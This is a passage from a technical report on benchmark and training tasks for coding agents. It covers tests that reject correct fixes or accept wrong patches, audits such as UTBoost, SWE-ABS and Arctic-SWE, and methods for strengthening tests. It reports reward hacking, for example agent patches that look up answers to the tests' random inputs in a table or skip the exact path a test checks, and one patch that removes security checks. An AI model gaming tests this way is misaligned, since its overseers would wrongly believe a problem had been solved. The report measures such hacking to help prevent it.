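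The accepted repairs raised the number of successes in eight attempts by an average of 2.1 across the 154 tasks measured before and after. On 92 unchanged tasks that Zhang and colleagues measured twice, the average didn't change, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. In another moto task, the tests required an exact error message that the issue didn't give. Adding one sentence that stated the message raised successes from zero to seven.

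A higher solve rate doesn't prove that a repair added only what was missing. In a task from DVC, a tool for managing data files, the tests directly called a function that the issue never mentioned. The repair had to name that function, which also told the agent where to make the change. Successes again rose from zero to seven, but this may be partly because the agent no longer had to find the fault.

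Repairing a problem statement also changes what the task measures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) distinguishes resolving an original issue from resolving an edited specification, and recommends reporting where added requirements came from and when they were added. This matters most for benchmarks meant to represent real issues. The problem statement for an injected bug is usually written by a model, so revising it doesn't make it less authentic.

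### Using witness fixes on injected bugs

The procedure needs little change for injected bugs, but the auditor must judge the witness against the damaged repository. If the injection removed the whole body of `page_count`, the witness is a reasonable repair, and the task is faulty because its tests reject it. If the injection only broke the rounding, the same witness would delete the remaining `max(1, ...)`, so the tests should reject it. The auditor can't tell these cases apart from the test results, which are the same in both.

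The audit also gives a reason to check combined bugs first, since they break the most tests. Among sometimes-solved tasks, 32 percent of those with four or more fail-to-pass tests were faulty, compared with 12 percent of those with one.

Cost is a greater obstacle. Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on models, without counting some of the agent runs. At that price, auditing a collection the size of SWE-smith would cost at least $65,000, while a new bug and its statement cost a few cents. A builder could save most of this by skipping the witnesses and relying on one model's reading of the assertions. In the audit, Claude's initial rating matched the final verdict on 91 percent of tasks and GPT's on 95 percent, though these figures overstate their accuracy because the same ratings helped determine the verdicts. Discarding a valid task by mistake would cost little, because injected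 bugs are cheap to replace.

Some witnesses take almost no extra work to find, because a builder who measures solve rates already has failed patches. If several attempts follow the statement and fail the same assertion in the same way, a model can review one of them as a possible witness. This catches the ambiguities that agents run into, but it misses a faulty test whenever the agents' patches happen to meet its unstated requirement.

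## How often tests accept wrong patches

Tests can also fail in the opposite direction, by accepting a patch that doesn't repair the bug. Take the `page_count` bug that loses a partly filled last page, with the two tests from the start of the report, and compare the original line with two wrong repairs:

```python
max(1, (items + size - 1) // size)    # original line
items // size + 1                     # always adds a page
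max(1, (items + 4) // size)           # assumes five items per page
```

| Call | Correct result | Always adds a page | Assumes five per page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `page_count(11, 5)`, fail-to-pass test | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `page_count(10, 5)`, pass-to-pass test | 2 | 3, **fails** | 2 |
| `page_count(11, 10)`, not tested | 2 | 2 | 1, **wrong but undetected** |

The patch that always adds a page passes the test that exposed the bug but fails the pass-to-pass test. The patch that assumes five items per page passes both. It gives the right answer for every list at that page size, so an agent that tries the example in the bug report will see nothing wrong. At ten items per page, it drops the last page of a multi-page list whenever that page holds five items or fewer.

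Adding the test `page_count(11, 10) == 2` would catch this patch, but other wrong patches would still pass. Tests check only a finite set of inputs, and a patch can do anything on the rest. In the extreme case, a patch is just a table of the tested inputs and their answers. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model look for wrong patches that pass the tests on 100 tasks from the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The model found such patches for 23 tasks, and one of the patches was a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

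### Plausible patches and overfitting

Researchers met this problem before language models could write patches. GenProg repaired C code by trying many edits and favouring those that passed more tests. Its developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined these patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect.

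For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches was even plausible. Some of the acceptance scripts had checked only that the program exited without an error code, and ignored its output. GenProg had produced a correct patch for just two of the 105 bugs. (In 36 of the 105 cases, the developers had changed the program's functionality on purpose, so there was no bug to fix.)

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a program that can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a block or making a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg, it found no patches.

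In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the problem with a second set of tests. They used 998 buggy versions of six short C programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool from a reference solution. GenProg repaired the programs using the instructor's tests. A patch had to pass all of those tests to count as a repair, but the median patch passed only 75 percent of the generated ones. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, a term from machine learning for a model that fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Patches overfitted more when GenProg had fewer tests. The students' fixes to their own programs also overfitted.

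For programs that already passed most of their tests, the repair tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. A healthy library with one injected bug is such a program. But a coding agent has less opportunity to overfit on any single task than GenProg, which used the tests to search for its patches. The agent usually works from a bug report and can't see the tests that will grade it. Reinforcement learning restores some of the pressure to overfit, because it rewards any patch that passes the tests.

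### Measurements on mined tasks

Some wrong patches pass because the grading software doesn't run the tests that would catch them. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. For *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, ignoring flaky tests and tests of coding style. Between 7.2 and 8.4 percent of each agent's patches failed a test that the reference fix passed. A builder of injected tasks can avoid this gap by grading with every test that passed before the injection.

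Even running all the existing tests doesn't check behaviour that none of them cover. Wang and colleagues had a model write new tests that pass on the agent's patch and fail on the reference fix, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6 percent of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. For the other 51, they couldn't tell from the issue or the repository which behaviour was right. They estimate that 11.0 percent of all passing patches are wrong, but this counts none of the uncertain cases, so the true figure could be much higher.

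One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's deletions. When automatic evaluation was off, the mathematics library SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates even for points with real coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. That removed the error, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a model write extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed every case in which the agent's patch and the reference fix gave different results. They found inadequate tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. For these tasks in Lite, the new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests (28.4 percent). For those in Verified, they rejected 92 of 584 (15.7 percent). These percentages cover only the tasks where the method found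 inadequate tests, so the rates across the full benchmarks would be much lower.

A wrong patch can pass because the tests omit a single case. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data in two columns, and the original test had values missing from both. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length. It passed the original test but failed when only one column had missing values. Yu and colleagues also found 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that had counted as passing because the grading software misread the test logs.

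Zhang and colleagues looked for wrong patches in SWE-Gym-Verified, their audited version of SWE-Gym. They collected 1,854 distinct passing patches that their 9-billion-parameter model wrote for a training set of 512 tasks. They counted a patch as a false positive only if two stronger models judged it wrong and a counterexample confirmed this. Each counterexample was a script that gave the same output on the unrepaired code and the reference fix but a different output on the patched code, which showed that the patch had broken something that used to work.

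This rule misses some errors. For the patch that assumes five items per page, `page_count(4, 2)` is a counterexample because the unrepaired code and the reference fix both return 2, while the patch returns 4. `page_count(11, 10)` does not count because the unrepaired code already returns 1 where the reference fix returns 2. A patch that returned 3 for eleven items at five per page but left the rest of the bug in place would break nothing that worked before, so no script could expose it under this rule.

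Even so, 26.1 percent of the patches were false positives. Another 37.3 percent were undetermined, and both models considered the rest, just over a third, correct. The 26.1 percent figure may slightly overstate the errors it covers, because when two of the researchers checked 15 of the false positives, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed that 12 were. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one false positive.

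### The Arctic-SWE audit

The studies so far examined patches that agents wrote to solve the task. For Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues asked whether a wrong patch *could* pass. They started with the 21,099 mined tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Of these, 310 had no container, and another 2,928 failed the before-and-after check or gave unreliable measurements. Many builders would have accepted the remaining 17,861.

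An auditing agent then put three questions to each task, in this order:

1. Does the reference fix resolve the issue?
2. Do the tests check what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state what the tests demand?

To check the tests, the agent wrote the correct alternatives described earlier and some plausible wrong patches, such as a partial fix or a shortcut that removes only the reported symptom. It based the wrong patches on the issue alone.

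| Verdict | Tasks | Share of 17,861 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Accepted after rewriting the issue | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| Tests too loose: a wrong patch earned full reward | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests too restrictive | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something else | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference fix doesn't fully resolve the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Rewriting failed or the agent made an error | 56 | 0.3% |

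In one task from the image library Pillow, the reported bug is that inverting a black-and-white image raises an error. The only test for this calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward. Another task is to add a property that identifies Python imports starting with a dot. The tests include no ordinary import with a dot in the middle, such as `foo.bar`, so a patch that checked for a dot anywhere passed them all.

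The audit can miss shortcuts, so Liu and colleagues describe their rate as a lower bound. It also wrongly labeled some test suites as weak. When the same model later tried to strengthen the tests, it reclassified 281 of the 5,351 suites as not weak.

Loose tests were most common in Scale-SWE, at 36 percent, followed by R2E-Gym at 28 percent and SWE-rebench V2 at 22 percent. In Scale-SWE, a model writes the task statement from the tests, much as builders do for injected bugs. This makes the tests less likely to require something the statement omits, but no better at catching a patch that ignores part of the statement.

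### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These figures might seem to show that SWE-Gym has much worse tests than SWE-bench Verified. They can't support that conclusion, because each study counted something different:

| Study | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches that fail when all of the project's tests run | 7.2–8.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches that a new test distinguishes from the reference fix | 29.6% |
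| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches that new tests reject, on tasks with weak tests only | 28.4% (Lite), 15.7% (Verified) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distinct passing patches from a small model that break something | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tasks for which an auditor wrote a wrong patch that passed | 30.0% |

The share of passing patches counted as wrong can depend heavily on the rule for confirming an error. Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with the reference fixes. 542 of the patches (40 percent) behaved differently on requirements stated in the instructions. Two models both judged 47 of them wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9 percent of all the patches compared. The auditing method *TestJack* rejected 43.5 percent of the passing attempts it examined on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts,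 so the confirmation rule may not explain the whole gap. But the TestJack rate is close to the 40 percent of patches that merely behaved differently in Rajan's comparison.

The measured rate also depends on whether a study counts tasks or patches. Liu and colleagues' auditing agent found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 22 percent of the tasks from SWE-rebench V2. Rajan examined 384 attempts by agents that had passed the tests on tasks from that collection, and judged nine of them (2.3 percent) wrong. Many tasks have a loophole in their tests that an agent trying to fix the bug never uses.

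The number of test loopholes a study finds depends on which model searches for them. Rajan had two Anthropic models write patches that pass the same tests without solving the issue, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The older model, Claude Sonnet 4, found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22 percent of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58 percent.

### How the rate depends on the agent

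Even if two studies use the same tests and the same definition of an error, a weaker agent will usually have a larger share of wrong patches among those that pass. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches and 40 are correct. If the tests accept all 40 correct patches and a quarter of the 60 wrong ones, 55 patches pass, and 15 of those (27 percent) are wrong.

If c is the share of patches that are correct and a is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, the wrong share of passing patches is

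a(1 − c) / (c + a(1 − c))

With a fixed at a quarter, agents of different ability get very different results from the same tests:

| Correct patches out of 100 | Wrong patches that pass | All patches that pass | Wrong share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 5 | 85 | 6% |
| 40 | 15 | 55 | 27% |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 86% |

Tests that reject correct fixes increase the share of wrong patches among those that pass. If the tests in the first example also reject a quarter of the 40 correct patches, 30 correct and 15 wrong patches pass, and the wrong share rises from 27 to 33 percent.

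Zhang and colleagues found that false positives made up between 19 and 36 percent of passing patches at every solve rate, rather than being concentrated in tasks that an agent rarely solves. This is probably because loose tests themselves raise the solve rate. If a task's tests accept a quarter of wrong patches, an agent that never finds the right fix will still pass about a quarter of the time, so a builder can't identify such a task by its solve rate.

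### Direct measurements on injected bugs

Tests might accept wrong patches more often for injected bugs than for mined ones, because nobody wrote a test for the injected bugs and the existing tests may check only one of their symptoms. But the injected bugs that pass the admission check tend to be in well-tested code, and many are small changes to otherwise correct code, so the simplest repair is often the right one.

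Rajan directly measured how often tests accept wrong patches on SWE-smith, using the successful attempts that Yang and colleagues selected as training data. For each task in a sample from 12 projects, Rajan took one patch whose text differed from that of the reference fix. A model read the task statement and both patches, then wrote a script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs and marked which inputs the statement described. Of the 873 patches with a usable result, 530 (61 percent) behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 169 (19.4 percent) did so on an input that the statement described.

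A reviewing model classified 91 of the 169 differences as harmless, for example because only the order or formatting of the output had changed, and 18 as unclear. It judged the other 60 wrong, which is 6.9 percent of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4 percent if both models have to agree and 10.5 percent if either is enough. After a later pass over the remaining attempts, Rajan put the total at 324 wrong fixes among the 5,016 that Yang and colleagues had used for training (6.5 percent).

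Some of the wrong fixes are ordinary mistakes, such as a patch that loads only 400 of a library's 589 lexers (components that split source code into tokens). Another removes two security checks from a login service. A few are clearly written just to pass the tests. One skips the exact path the test examines, and another recognises the random numbers the tests generate and looks up the answers in a table. Either would be hard to write without having read the tests, which SWE-smith leaves in the repository.

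Rajan applied the same procedure to 485 successful attempts on R2E-Gym, whose tasks come from real commits, and judged 26 wrong (5.4 percent). The difference from the 6.9 percent for injected bugs is small enough to be chance, so by this measure tests seem to accept wrong patches about as often for injected bugs as for mined ones. But the projects and attempts differed, no person checked the verdicts, and the models that wrote the scripts and reviewed the patches all came from Anthropic.

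A clearer difference was that 59 percent of the R2E-Gym patches departed from the reference fix only on inputs that the statement didn't describe, compared with 41 percent for SWE-smith. Rajan attributes this to the reference fixes in R2E-Gym being real feature commits, which allow many valid implementations, while those in SWE-smith reverse a small change. A difference from the reference fix should therefore be stronger evidence of an error when the bug is injected. It still isn't proof, because in 15 of the harmless cases from SWE-smith, the agent's patch followed the statement more closely than the reference fix did. In those cases, the model-written statement didn't match the original code.

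The 6.5 percent also depends on the agents that made the attempts, mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rate could be much higher for a weak model starting reinforcement learning on the same tasks. About 36 percent of all the attempts that Yang and colleagues ran passed. If 6.5 percent of those were wrong, and the tests rejected no correct fixes, then the tests accepted about 3.5 percent of all wrong attempts. Suppose a much weaker agent solves only 5 tasks in 100 correctly, and its wrong attempts pass at the same rate. Three or four wrong attempts would then pass, making up about 40 percent of its passing attempts. This is a rough calculation, since a weaker agent makes different mistakes and some failed attempts may never have produced a patch.

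## Strengthening tests without rejecting correct fixes

A builder who finds that a task's tests accept wrong patches can discard the task or add tests. An added test has to reject wrong patches and still accept every correct one, including those that look nothing like the reference fix. Because a patch has to pass every test, adding one can remove false positives (wrong patches that pass) and create false negatives (correct patches that fail), but it can't fix existing false negatives. False negatives also accumulate as tests are added. If five new tests each independently rejected 2 percent of correct fixes, together they would reject nearly 10 percent.

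Researchers developed these methods on mined tasks. The methods should also work on injected bugs, which have the required reference fix and working container, though the error rates may differ.

### A good test and a bad one for `page_count`

A test with another page size catches the earlier wrong repair that assumes five items per page, `max(1, (items + 4) // size)`:

```python
def test_other_page_size():
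    assert page_count(11, 10) == 2
```

Now suppose the original code did its rounding in a separate function, and the injection deleted that function:

```python
def _round_up(items, size):
    return (items + size - 1) // size

def page_count(items, size):
    return max(1, _round_up(items, size))    # after injection: max(1, items // size)
```

A model that reads the reference fix could easily write a test for the helper:

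```python
def test_round_up():
    assert _round_up(11, 10) == 2
```

| Version of the code | `page_count(11, 10) == 2` | `_round_up(11, 10) == 2` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference fix | 2, passes | 2, passes |
| Buggy code | 1, fails | no such function, fails |
| Wrong repair with the constant 4 | 1, fails | no such function, fails |
| Correct repair, `max(1, -(-items // size))` | 2, passes | no such function, **fails** |

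Both tests pass on the reference fix and fail on the buggy code and the wrong repair. A builder who ran only those three versions would keep both tests. But the test of `_round_up` rejects a correct repair, because the agent cannot learn from the statement or the damaged code that the helper existed. To discover this by running code, the builder needs a correct fix that differs from the reference.

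### How accidents become requirements

If a builder keeps every generated test that passes on the reference fix, some of those tests will require behavior that nobody intended. For example, the original `page_count` returns 2 pages for 10.5 items at five per page, because (10.5 + 4) // 5 is 2, while the version with two minus signs returns 3. Nobody intended the function to handle half-items, but a test that copied the reference fix's output would require 2 and reject the second version, even though it is correct for every real list.

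Developers' own tests can also reject correct fixes. Liu and colleagues describe a mined task from Azure's Linux agent, whose help text left out an option. The developer's fix happened to change `usage()` to return the help text as a string instead of printing it, and the only fail-to-pass test checks for the option in that string. An auditing agent added the option but left `usage()` printing the text. Its patch corrected the help text but failed the test, so it earned no reward.

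The reference fix is somewhat better evidence of what a repair should do when the bug was injected, because the fix is the library's published code and users may rely even on its unplanned behaviour. A repair that changes behaviour the injection left intact has arguably caused new damage. This argument doesn't cover behaviour that the injection deleted, because the agent may have no way to discover it.

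### Finding what the tests miss

To add a useful test, a builder first needs to know which wrong patches the existing tests accept. In UTBoost, Yu and colleagues look for them among patches that agents have already written:

1. A model receives the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project. It picks the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belong.
2. The model writes tests for those places. Yu and colleagues drew 61 samples per task, nearly all at settings that make the output more varied.
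3. Software runs the new tests on the reference fix and on agents' patches that passed the original tests.
4. If the results differ, the software flags the task as suspicious and two researchers review it.

Human review is needed to confirm an error, because a difference alone could also mean that the new test is too strict or that the reference fix itself fails it. The model costs about $1.60 per task, but the researchers' time limits how many tasks they can process. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises the further objection that the method can find a gap only if some agent has written a patch that exploits it.

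A later system with the same lead author removes this dependence by writing its own wrong patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, start from the issue, the reference fix and the tests in the pull request, and proceed as follows:

1. A model writes a first set of tests, including corner cases.
2. The model looks for tests that depend on details of the reference fix, such as an exact error message, and rewrites them to check only whether the issue is resolved. The system keeps the rewritten tests that the reference fix passes.
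3. Software traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them, a technique called program slicing. If the tests never run some of these lines, the model writes tests that do.
4. The model alters the reference fix to produce plausible wrong patches that pass the original tests.
5. Three models vote on whether each altered patch concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the reference fix.
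6. If the vote says that a patch behaves differently but it passes every test so far, the model writes a test to reject it. If the vote says that a patch is equivalent but it fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

On `page_count`, tracing which lines run would not help, because the existing tests already run the whole function. Altering the reference fix could produce the repair with the constant 4, and the system would then write a test with a different page size. Tests aimed at wrong patches also added more than line coverage did across the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The initial tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 tasks. Tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and tests aimed at wrong patches raised it to 251.

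The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8 percent), which lowered the top agent's score from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, on 10 tasks. SWE-ABS cost about $5 for each task on which it rejected a patch, compared with $80 for UTBoost.

Some rejections by stronger tests are debatable. One Django issue asks for a database client to pass the user's password through an environment variable, which has to be a string. The reference fix converts the password with `str()`, but 25 of the agents' patches don't. Those patches passed the original test, which uses only a text password, and failed a new test that uses a non-string password. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, although their summary of the issue doesn't mention non-string passwords. Whether a correct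 fix has to handle them depends on what the rest of Django allows.

They also examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Every category they used is a kind of error, so the analysis doesn't measure how many rejected patches were correct.

### Keeping the tests independent of the reference fix

SWE-ABS rewrites the tests and uses voting on altered patches to avoid rejecting correct alternative fixes. But when Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 tasks with tests that still required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections.

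Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent. This is a share of tasks rather than of correct patches, and its denominator includes the many tasks on which the new tests rejected nothing. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number with a rejected patch from 251 to 206, so without manual inspection the new tests would have been too strict on 45 of those 251 tasks (18 percent). Few builders could inspect tens of thousands of injected bugs by hand.

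Li and colleagues replace most of the manual work with a mechanical check. They alter the reference fix using 32 kinds of small edit, such as negating a condition, and also have a model write variants. On 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one variant passed the existing tests even though a model had judged that it behaved differently. Another prompt then asks for tests that use only the project's public interface. Li and colleagues keep a test if it meets these conditions:

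- It passes on the reference fix.
- It fails on at least one of the variants that had passed.
- It still passes after software rewrites the reference fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables and functions or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.
- A model judges that it checks behaviour rather than a detail of the implementation.

Renaming `_round_up` would make the earlier bad test fail, so this procedure would discard it. The rewrites are less useful for catching tests that check accidental results, because they keep every output the same. The test that requires 2 pages for 10.5 items and a test that requires the exact wording of an error message would both pass on every rewrite, so only the model's judgement can reject them.

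The procedure produced 1,014 tests for 211 tasks and lowered the solve rates of the ten best agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percent. For another 174 tasks, a variant passed the existing tests but the procedure produced no new test. Some of those variants may have been acceptable alternatives, and in other cases the model may have failed to write a good test.

When bugs are injected, the builder already has some material for strengthening the tests. An edit that the admission check discarded may show what the tests miss, if it is close to the injected bug. The builder would first have to screen out edits that don't change the program's behavior.

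### Turning counterexamples into tests

Agents' patches can protect correct fixes as well as expose gaps. Zhang and colleagues turned the counterexample scripts for their 484 confirmed false positives into candidate pass-to-pass tests. They kept a test only if it

- passed on both the unrepaired code and the reference fix,
- failed on the wrong patch that it came from, and
- passed on every other passing patch for the task, apart from confirmed false positives.

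The task also needed at least one such patch besides the reference fix, to show that the test accepts a different solution. Zhang and colleagues then collected passing patches from later training runs and used half of them for a further check. They deleted any test that rejected a patch unless two models both judged that patch wrong. An AI reviewer examined 30 of the remaining rejections and considered them all correct.

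This left 493 tests on 143 tasks. They rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches (55 percent), but only 25 percent of the false positives in a sample of passing patches from training. The second rate is probably lower because patches can be wrong in many ways and each test comes from one particular error.

Another 81 tasks had known false positives but received no new tests, most often because the reference fix was the only passing patch that wasn't a false positive. That left no other correct patch for checking whether a new test would accept correct fixes. The method therefore tends to fail on the tasks that most need stronger tests.

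It also misses incomplete repairs, because the new tests have the same limits as the counterexamples. For the repair with the constant 4, the procedure could add `page_count(4, 2) == 2` but not `page_count(11, 10) == 2`.

### Strengthening thousands of test suites

Liu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with the 5,351 mined tasks where their audit had found that a wrong patch could earn full reward. They left out another 307 tasks with loose tests because the reference fix didn't fully resolve the issue, so agreement with it would prove little.

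For each task, an agent receives the issue, the reference fix and editable copies of the test files. It may tighten existing assertions or add new tests. Every new check must follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The instructions rule out checks that depend on private helpers, on how often one function calls another, on constants in the implementation, or on the reference fix's wording. Software then confirms that the reference fix passes the edited tests and the buggy code fails them.

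Liu and colleagues recovered 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks (91.7 percent) with this procedure. Of the rest, the agent reclassified 281 suites as not weak, and the system went back to the original tests for 154 tasks, mostly because those tests, when rerun, no longer separated the buggy code from the reference fix. The agent ran out of turns on the remaining seven.

Some of the repairs are simple. One test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which passes for any non-empty list, although it looks as if it requires exactly one item. The second argument is only the message to print on failure. The agent replaced the assertion with a comparison against the exact list that the function should return.

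However, the 91.7 percent may include suites that are still weak. The final check only confirms that the tests distinguish the reference fix from the buggy code, which the original tests already did, so an edit that achieved nothing could pass. In 114 of the accepted tasks, the agent added tests that never became part of the grading, so they may have had no effect on the reward. The final check also doesn't include any alternative correct fix, so the instructions are the main protection against tests that are too strict. For example, if the agent wrote `_round_up(11, 10) == 2`, the final check would accept it even though it breaks the instructions.

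Liu and colleagues later added a stricter check, in which the agent must also supply a wrong patch that passes the old tests and fails the new ones. They have run it on only 20 tasks. One task asks for doccmd, a program that runs commands on code examples in documentation, to search whole directories. A wrong patch that looked only for files ending in `.md` or `.rst` passed the original tests, although users can choose other file endings. The agent came up with the same shortcut without having seen that patch, and three of its four new tests rejected it. This check shows that the new tests catch at least one relevant error. A builder could pair it with a witness fix, which the new tests would have to accept.

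### How well models write these tests

All these methods depend on a model that can write discriminating tests. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, measure a basic part of this skill. A model reads an issue from SWE-bench Verified and the buggy project, without the reference fix, and writes a test. The attempt succeeds if the test fails on the buggy code and passes once the reference fix is in place:

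| Model that writes the test | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before training | 22.2% |
| The same model after imitation training | 39.6% |
| The same model after further reinforcement learning | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that it imitated | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% |

Imitation training used 5,000 examples, and doubling that number didn't help. Reinforcement learning improved results more than imitation training did, but even the strongest model in the table failed on about one issue in eight. Strengthening tests is easier, because the builder can show the model the reference fix and discard any test that the fix fails.

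A test that passes this check can still be too loose or too strict, so the reward in reinforcement learning also depends on up to eight other patches for the same issue. Tao and colleagues average the share of correct patches that the test accepts and the share of wrong patches that it rejects. Suppose there are eight patches for `page_count`, four correct ones that don't use the helper and four wrong ones that use the constant 4. The test with another page size scores (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 and gets the full reward of 1.0. The test of `_round_up` rejects all eight patches, so it scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.2.

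This reward covers both halves of the problem, but the benchmark's own hidden tests determine which patches count as correct. If those tests accept a wrong patch, the model loses reward for writing a better test that rejects it. Training a model to strengthen tests would require labels from another source, such as confirmed counterexamples.

A repair agent can do worse with bad tests than with none. Tao and colleagues had an untrained repair agent revise its patches until they passed a generated test, within a limited number of rounds. The agent solved 61.2 percent of the issues without a generated test, 57.3 percent with tests from the untrained model and 65.3 percent with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol.

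Writing tests that catch many different errors is harder still. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write complete test suites for 165 existing command-line programs, given detailed specifications. It then ran the suites on altered versions of each program, about 74 per program on average, each of which breaks one requirement. A suite's mutation score is the share of altered versions it catches. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, scored 55.5 percent, the one using GPT-6 Astra scored 50.1 percent, and the other four scored below 40 percent.

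Of the generated tests, 88 percent were valid, meaning that they passed on the original program. The agents mainly overlooked combinations of inputs. For example, according to the specification for the code-search tool ast-grep, one command accepts several files, but an altered version ignores every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the error, while Claude Opus 5 used two files and caught it.

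These scores probably understate how well models could strengthen the tests for one injected bug, since the agents had to cover a whole program without knowing where the errors would be. In a further experiment, which is closer to using a reference fix, Egashira and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program while it wrote its tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4 to 98.4 percent, but the mutation score hardly changed, from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. Running the correct program helped the model avoid tests that expected the wrong behavior, but it didn't help the model think of the missing cases. A wrong patch, such as the one with the constant 4, gives the model a specific case to look for.

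## What the checks change in trained agents

Auditing a task can take far more work than injecting another bug, so a builder needs to know whether auditing produces better agents. That depends partly on the training method. A wrong test result affects only one example in imitation learning, but in reinforcement learning it also changes how much the model learns from its other attempts at the same task.

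### Imitation learning on injected bugs

Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of SWE-smith bug by training a small model on each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 1,000 tasks of each kind. A 7-billion-parameter model then learned from 507 of the successful attempts, the most that every kind could supply. The last column gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each trained model solved:

| Bugs in the training tasks | Claude's successful attempts | Benchmark tasks solved |
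| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed pull requests | 557 | 9.2% (± 1.7) |
| Functions rewritten without seeing the original | 507 | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
| Mechanical edits | 745 | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| Functions modified to add a bug | 802 | 5.7% (± 1.5) |

Asking a model to modify a function had the highest yield of the four methods, 56 percent, but gave the worst training data. The difference is uncertain, because the error range for modified functions slightly overlaps those for rewritten functions and mechanical edits. Only the range for reversed pull requests lies entirely above it. The other three methods are too close to rank.

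All these bugs had passed the same admission check, so the check can't explain the difference. Modified functions were the easiest for Claude to repair, but mechanical edits were nearly as easy, and training on them produced a better model. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four levels of estimated difficulty, using 500 successful attempts per model. From the easiest level to the hardest, the models solved 12.4, 10.8, 13.6 and 12.2 percent of the benchmark, showing no trend with difficulty.

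Realism is another possible explanation. Engineers who judged bugs for Chen and colleagues found modified functions much less realistic than rewritten ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model told to add a bug makes a small local change unlike programmers' mistakes, while a model that fails at a rewrite makes its errors by accident. But mechanical edits don't imitate programmers' mistakes either, and a model trained on them did about as well as one trained on rewritten functions.

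The type of task statement made even less difference. Yang and colleagues gave 600 reversed pull requests four different statements and trained a model on 259 successful attempts for each:

| Task statement | Claude's successful attempts | Benchmark tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original issue text | 319 | 7.8% (± 1.8) |
| Bug report written by a model | 328 | 7.7% (± 1.5) |
| Code and output of a failing test | 390 | 7.3% (± 1.9) |
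| Fixed template | 259 | 6.4% (± 1.5) |

All four error ranges overlap. Showing Claude a failing test helped it solve more tasks, but the model trained on those attempts tried to reproduce bugs much less often. Yang and colleagues attribute the model's slightly lower score to this, but the 0.4-point gap may be due to chance. The fixed template also made Claude's attempts more alike, with 31 percent fewer distinct actions than when it was given model-written reports.

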